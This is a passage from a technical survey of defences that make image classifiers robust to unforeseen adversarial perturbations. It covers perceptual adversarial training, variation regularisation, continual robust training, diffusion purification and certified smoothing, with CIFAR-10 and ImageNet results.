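The penalty is zero inside the limit, where the attack just raises the lead of the strongest wrong class. The search starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplies it by ten after each run that ends outside the limit, for up to five runs. If the picture is still outside, a final projection uses the gradient of the distance to estimate how far to move it back. The projection repeats until the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, which usually takes two or three rounds. The attack also measures its steps in LPIPS. It tries a tiny step, checks how much the distance changes and rescales the step accordingly.

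Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of the attack that raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 within one run and skips the projection. Some training images may therefore exceed the limit, which would invalidate a test but does little harm in training. The LPIPS network can be the classifier itself or a separate network such as AlexNet. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an $L_2$ budget of 1.

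| Training | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, worst-case loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

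Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, yet it produced a network that matched or beat the one trained on all of them, in about a quarter of the training time. On ImageNet-100, perceptual training reached a union accuracy of 32.5% over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for $L_2$ training. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network.

This is a good result, but calling these attacks "unforeseen" overstates how much they differ from the changes used in training. LPA worked on nearly every picture that the $L_2$ attack or stAdv worked on, so the range of changes covered in training already included most of what those attacks do. That range doesn't include stickers or other conspicuous changes, and LPA itself still fools the network on more than nine pictures in ten.

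The evidence for LPIPS comes from a study in which online workers saw two pictures for a second each and said whether they were the same. For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the share of "different" answers with the average LPIPS distance, and found a correlation of 0.94 when LPIPS was computed with AlexNet. Fazlija and colleagues found that LPIPS and similar measures were poor at ranking individual pictures. Both findings can hold because averages hide most of the variation between pictures. LPIPS still seems useful for setting comparable budgets for different attacks.

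### Limiting how far the outputs can move

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when training on one perturbation set $S$ protects against a larger set $T$ that contains it. Let $h(x)$ be the network's features, which in most of their experiments are simply the logits. The variation over $T$ is the largest distance between the features of two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

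$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x', x'' \in T(x)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

Suppose the loss can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between features. The worst picture in $S$ and the worst picture in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features are on average at most $V(h,T)$ apart. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T - L_S \le K \cdot V(h, T).$$

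The defender doesn't know $T$, so can't compute the right-hand side. Variation regularisation adds $\lambda V(h, S)$ to the training loss, in the hope that features which vary little over $S$ will also vary little over $T$. Dai and colleagues prove that this relationship holds between norm balls for certain linear features, and measurements on 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks fit the same pattern for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. They have no such proof for neural networks and warn that the bound can be very loose.

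The method works better than its theory would guarantee. For a ResNet-18 trained on $L_2$ changes to CIFAR-10, it raised the share of pictures classified correctly under both stAdv and the training attack from 0.8% to 34.4%. Union accuracy, the share classified correctly under every attack tested, rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With $L_\infty$ training, union accuracy rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten points. Some loss is unsurprising, because a network can reduce its variation to zero by giving every picture the same output, which makes it useless. Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%, but raised union accuracy over four attacks by only one point.

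### Adding new attacks to a trained classifier

A defender can also update the network as new attacks appear. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* allows a new attack to do more damage at first, but requires the network to recover within a set time without losing its resistance to older attacks.

Fine-tuning on only the newest attack fails the second requirement. A CIFAR-10 network was first trained against $L_2$ attacks, then fine-tuned on stAdv, $L_\infty$ and ReColorAdv in turn. Its accuracy under stAdv was 54.5% after the stAdv update, 11.2% after the $L_\infty$ update and 3.9% after the ReColorAdv update. Its final union accuracy over the four attacks was 2.5%. Mixing older attacks back in, and choosing those with higher losses more often, raised this to 29.4%.

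A penalty related to variation regularisation raised it again, to 34.9%. The penalty limits how far an attack can move the logits from those of the original picture. Initial training and three updates took 26.9 hours in all, with each update taking about three hours. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took 61.1 hours and reached 37.4%. Retraining from scratch also gave better results than updating on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

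The penalty also helps before the first update. With only $L_2$ training, the network had 48.2% accuracy under stAdv with the penalty and 2.1% without it. These gains depend on the penalty's strength. At half the strength, another network had 17.4% accuracy under stAdv and 5.9% union accuracy over twelve attacks.

### Cleaning the picture first

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the attack from the picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds noise to the incoming picture $x_a$,

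$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

and a diffusion model then removes the noise step by step before an ordinary network classifies the result. The noise should drown the attacker's pattern. Too little leaves the pattern in place, while too much also destroys the object.

DiffPure needs no training on any attack. In the first tests on CIFAR-10, it kept 70.0% accuracy under pixel changes of 8/255 and 55.0% under stAdv, where perceptual training had kept 46.4%. These figures come from 512 images because the process takes a lot of computation.

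The first tests of diffusion purifiers were weak because of how they computed the gradient. Backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps needs more memory than most computers have, so these tests reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared this with a simpler method that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps and backpropagates through those. Under pixel attacks averaged over 20 random runs, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the reconstructed gradient and 46.8% with the simpler method. With BPDA, which treats the purifier's output as equal to its input, accuracy was 81.5%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA's assumption suits mild filters and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers noticeably change even an unattacked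 picture.

Warps reduced DiffPure's accuracy far more than pixel changes did. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) computed the exact gradient, saving memory by recomputing parts of the process during the backward pass. DiffPure then kept only 12.9% accuracy under stAdv, compared with 40.6% to 44.5% under pixel changes. The 2022 test had measured 55.0% under stAdv with a smaller classifier behind the purifier, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the larger network is unlikely to explain so large a drop. *ADBM* (2024) criticised both 2023 tests as incomplete but still measured 42% to 49% under pixel changes with a range of noise levels, so the pixel figure seems fairly settled. Noise is probably a poor remedy for warps because a bent edge can look just like a natural edge, and a model that restores natural-looking pictures may leave it bent.

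Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network can lower its accuracy under attack. In the 2023 re-test, one such network by itself had 69.0% accuracy under pixel attacks, but 58.2% behind a purifier.

The exact-gradient study also proposed a replacement that uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. It adds noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise once for each class label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. This classifier scored 93.55% both on unaltered pictures and under stAdv, and two related defences lost only 0.4 points each. But pixel changes of 8/255 reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 35.9%, which is a reason to check the stAdv attack before crediting the defence. The paper checks its gradients for one of the related defences, but with pixel attacks. A convincing test for warps would raise the limit on the flow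 until accuracy falls, and would also try searches that don't use gradients.

DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, spreads smooth changes over large areas of an image and uses LPIPS to keep them inconspicuous. According to *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%, while a newer purifier called AAOpt kept about 85% and TARO's own method did better. TARO also withstood images made to fool DiffPure. This is weak evidence of robustness, though, because those images weren't designed to fool TARO, and DiffPure itself looked strong until someone built a better attack for it.

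### Proving that no setting changes the answer

All these accuracies come from searches, and a better search could lower them. A certificate rules that out for a stated range of changes. Checking Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 rotations and shifts doesn't provide a certificate, because a network that classifies an image correctly at two neighbouring settings can still misclassify it between them.

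Randomised smoothing can close such gaps. The classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture and outputs the most common label. If that label has probability $p > \frac{1}{2}$, it remains the most common under every pixel change with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

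To certify sideways shifts, the tester needs test positions close enough together that every shift in between lies within the radius of one of them. Suppose neighbouring values in a CIFAR-10 picture typically differ by 0.1. A shift of a tenth of a pixel then changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.01, which gives an $L_2$ distance of 0.55. Positions 0.2 pixels apart are close enough, and 30 of them cover every shift of up to 3 pixels either way, provided the label is the same and $p$ is at least 0.9 at each position.

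Testing three parameters at 30 settings each takes 27,000 checks, and somewhat more in practice because the errors add up. That is slow but possible. A free flow field on the same picture has 2,048 parameters, so even two settings for each would require $2^{2048}$ checks, a number with 617 digits.

In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues combined smoothing with this kind of covering in a system called TSS. It certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for all rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Engstrom and colleagues' best ImageNet network, with worst-of-10 training and voting, kept 56.5% accuracy on a grid of rotations and shifts. The two tests differ, but certified accuracy is usually much lower than accuracy measured by searching for attacks. Tramèr and Boneh made the same point about certified defences in general and expected the gap to widen with several kinds of change.

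For a flow field, the proof has to cover all the allowed displacements at once. One method computes the lowest and highest values each pixel could take. If a pixel has the value 100, its right-hand neighbour 200 and its other neighbours 100, a displacement of up to 0.3 pixels gives a range of 100 to 130. The method then passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, and checks that the correct class still scores highest.

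Treating each pixel's range as independent makes the proof much weaker. If two adjacent pixels both range from 100 to 130, the proof has to allow for any difference between them from $-30$ to $30$. But a smooth warp moves both in nearly the same way, so the real difference may hardly change. In 2020, Anian Ruoss and colleagues published the first certificates against flow fields, and they added constraints that link neighbouring displacements to recover some of the lost strength.

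Wasserstein balls allow a version of smoothing in which the noise moves brightness between neighbouring pixels, a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2019. With Laplace noise of scale $b$, moving brightness at a total cost of $r$ can raise the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most $e^{r/b}$. The wrong labels start with a combined probability of $1-p$ and stay below one half as long as

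$$r < b \ln \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

One channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels and a total brightness of 1, so the average pixel has a brightness of about 0.001. Noise much larger than this would obscure the picture. With $b = 0.001$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 0.0039. This is smaller than the radius of 0.005 at which Wu and colleagues' attack reduced an ordinary network to 3.4% accuracy, and far smaller than the distance of 1 that results from shifting the whole picture by one pixel.

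| Certificate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts | Every setting in the range, with one way of blending pixels | A camera that moves round the object, larger angles, added noise |
| Flow fields | Every flow within the cap and any smoothness limit | Larger warps, new colours, stickers |
| Wasserstein ball | Small movements of brightness | Darkening, and shifts of even one pixel |

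Smoothing's guarantee applies to the classifier with its noise and voting, not to the network alone. The certificate can also be wrong, with a small probability that the tester sets in advance, because the software estimates $p$ from random samples.

Separate certificates for two kinds of change don't cover both at once. A network certified separately against rotations and pixel changes could still misclassify a picture that is slightly rotated and slightly noisy, as in Tramèr and Boneh's blended attack.
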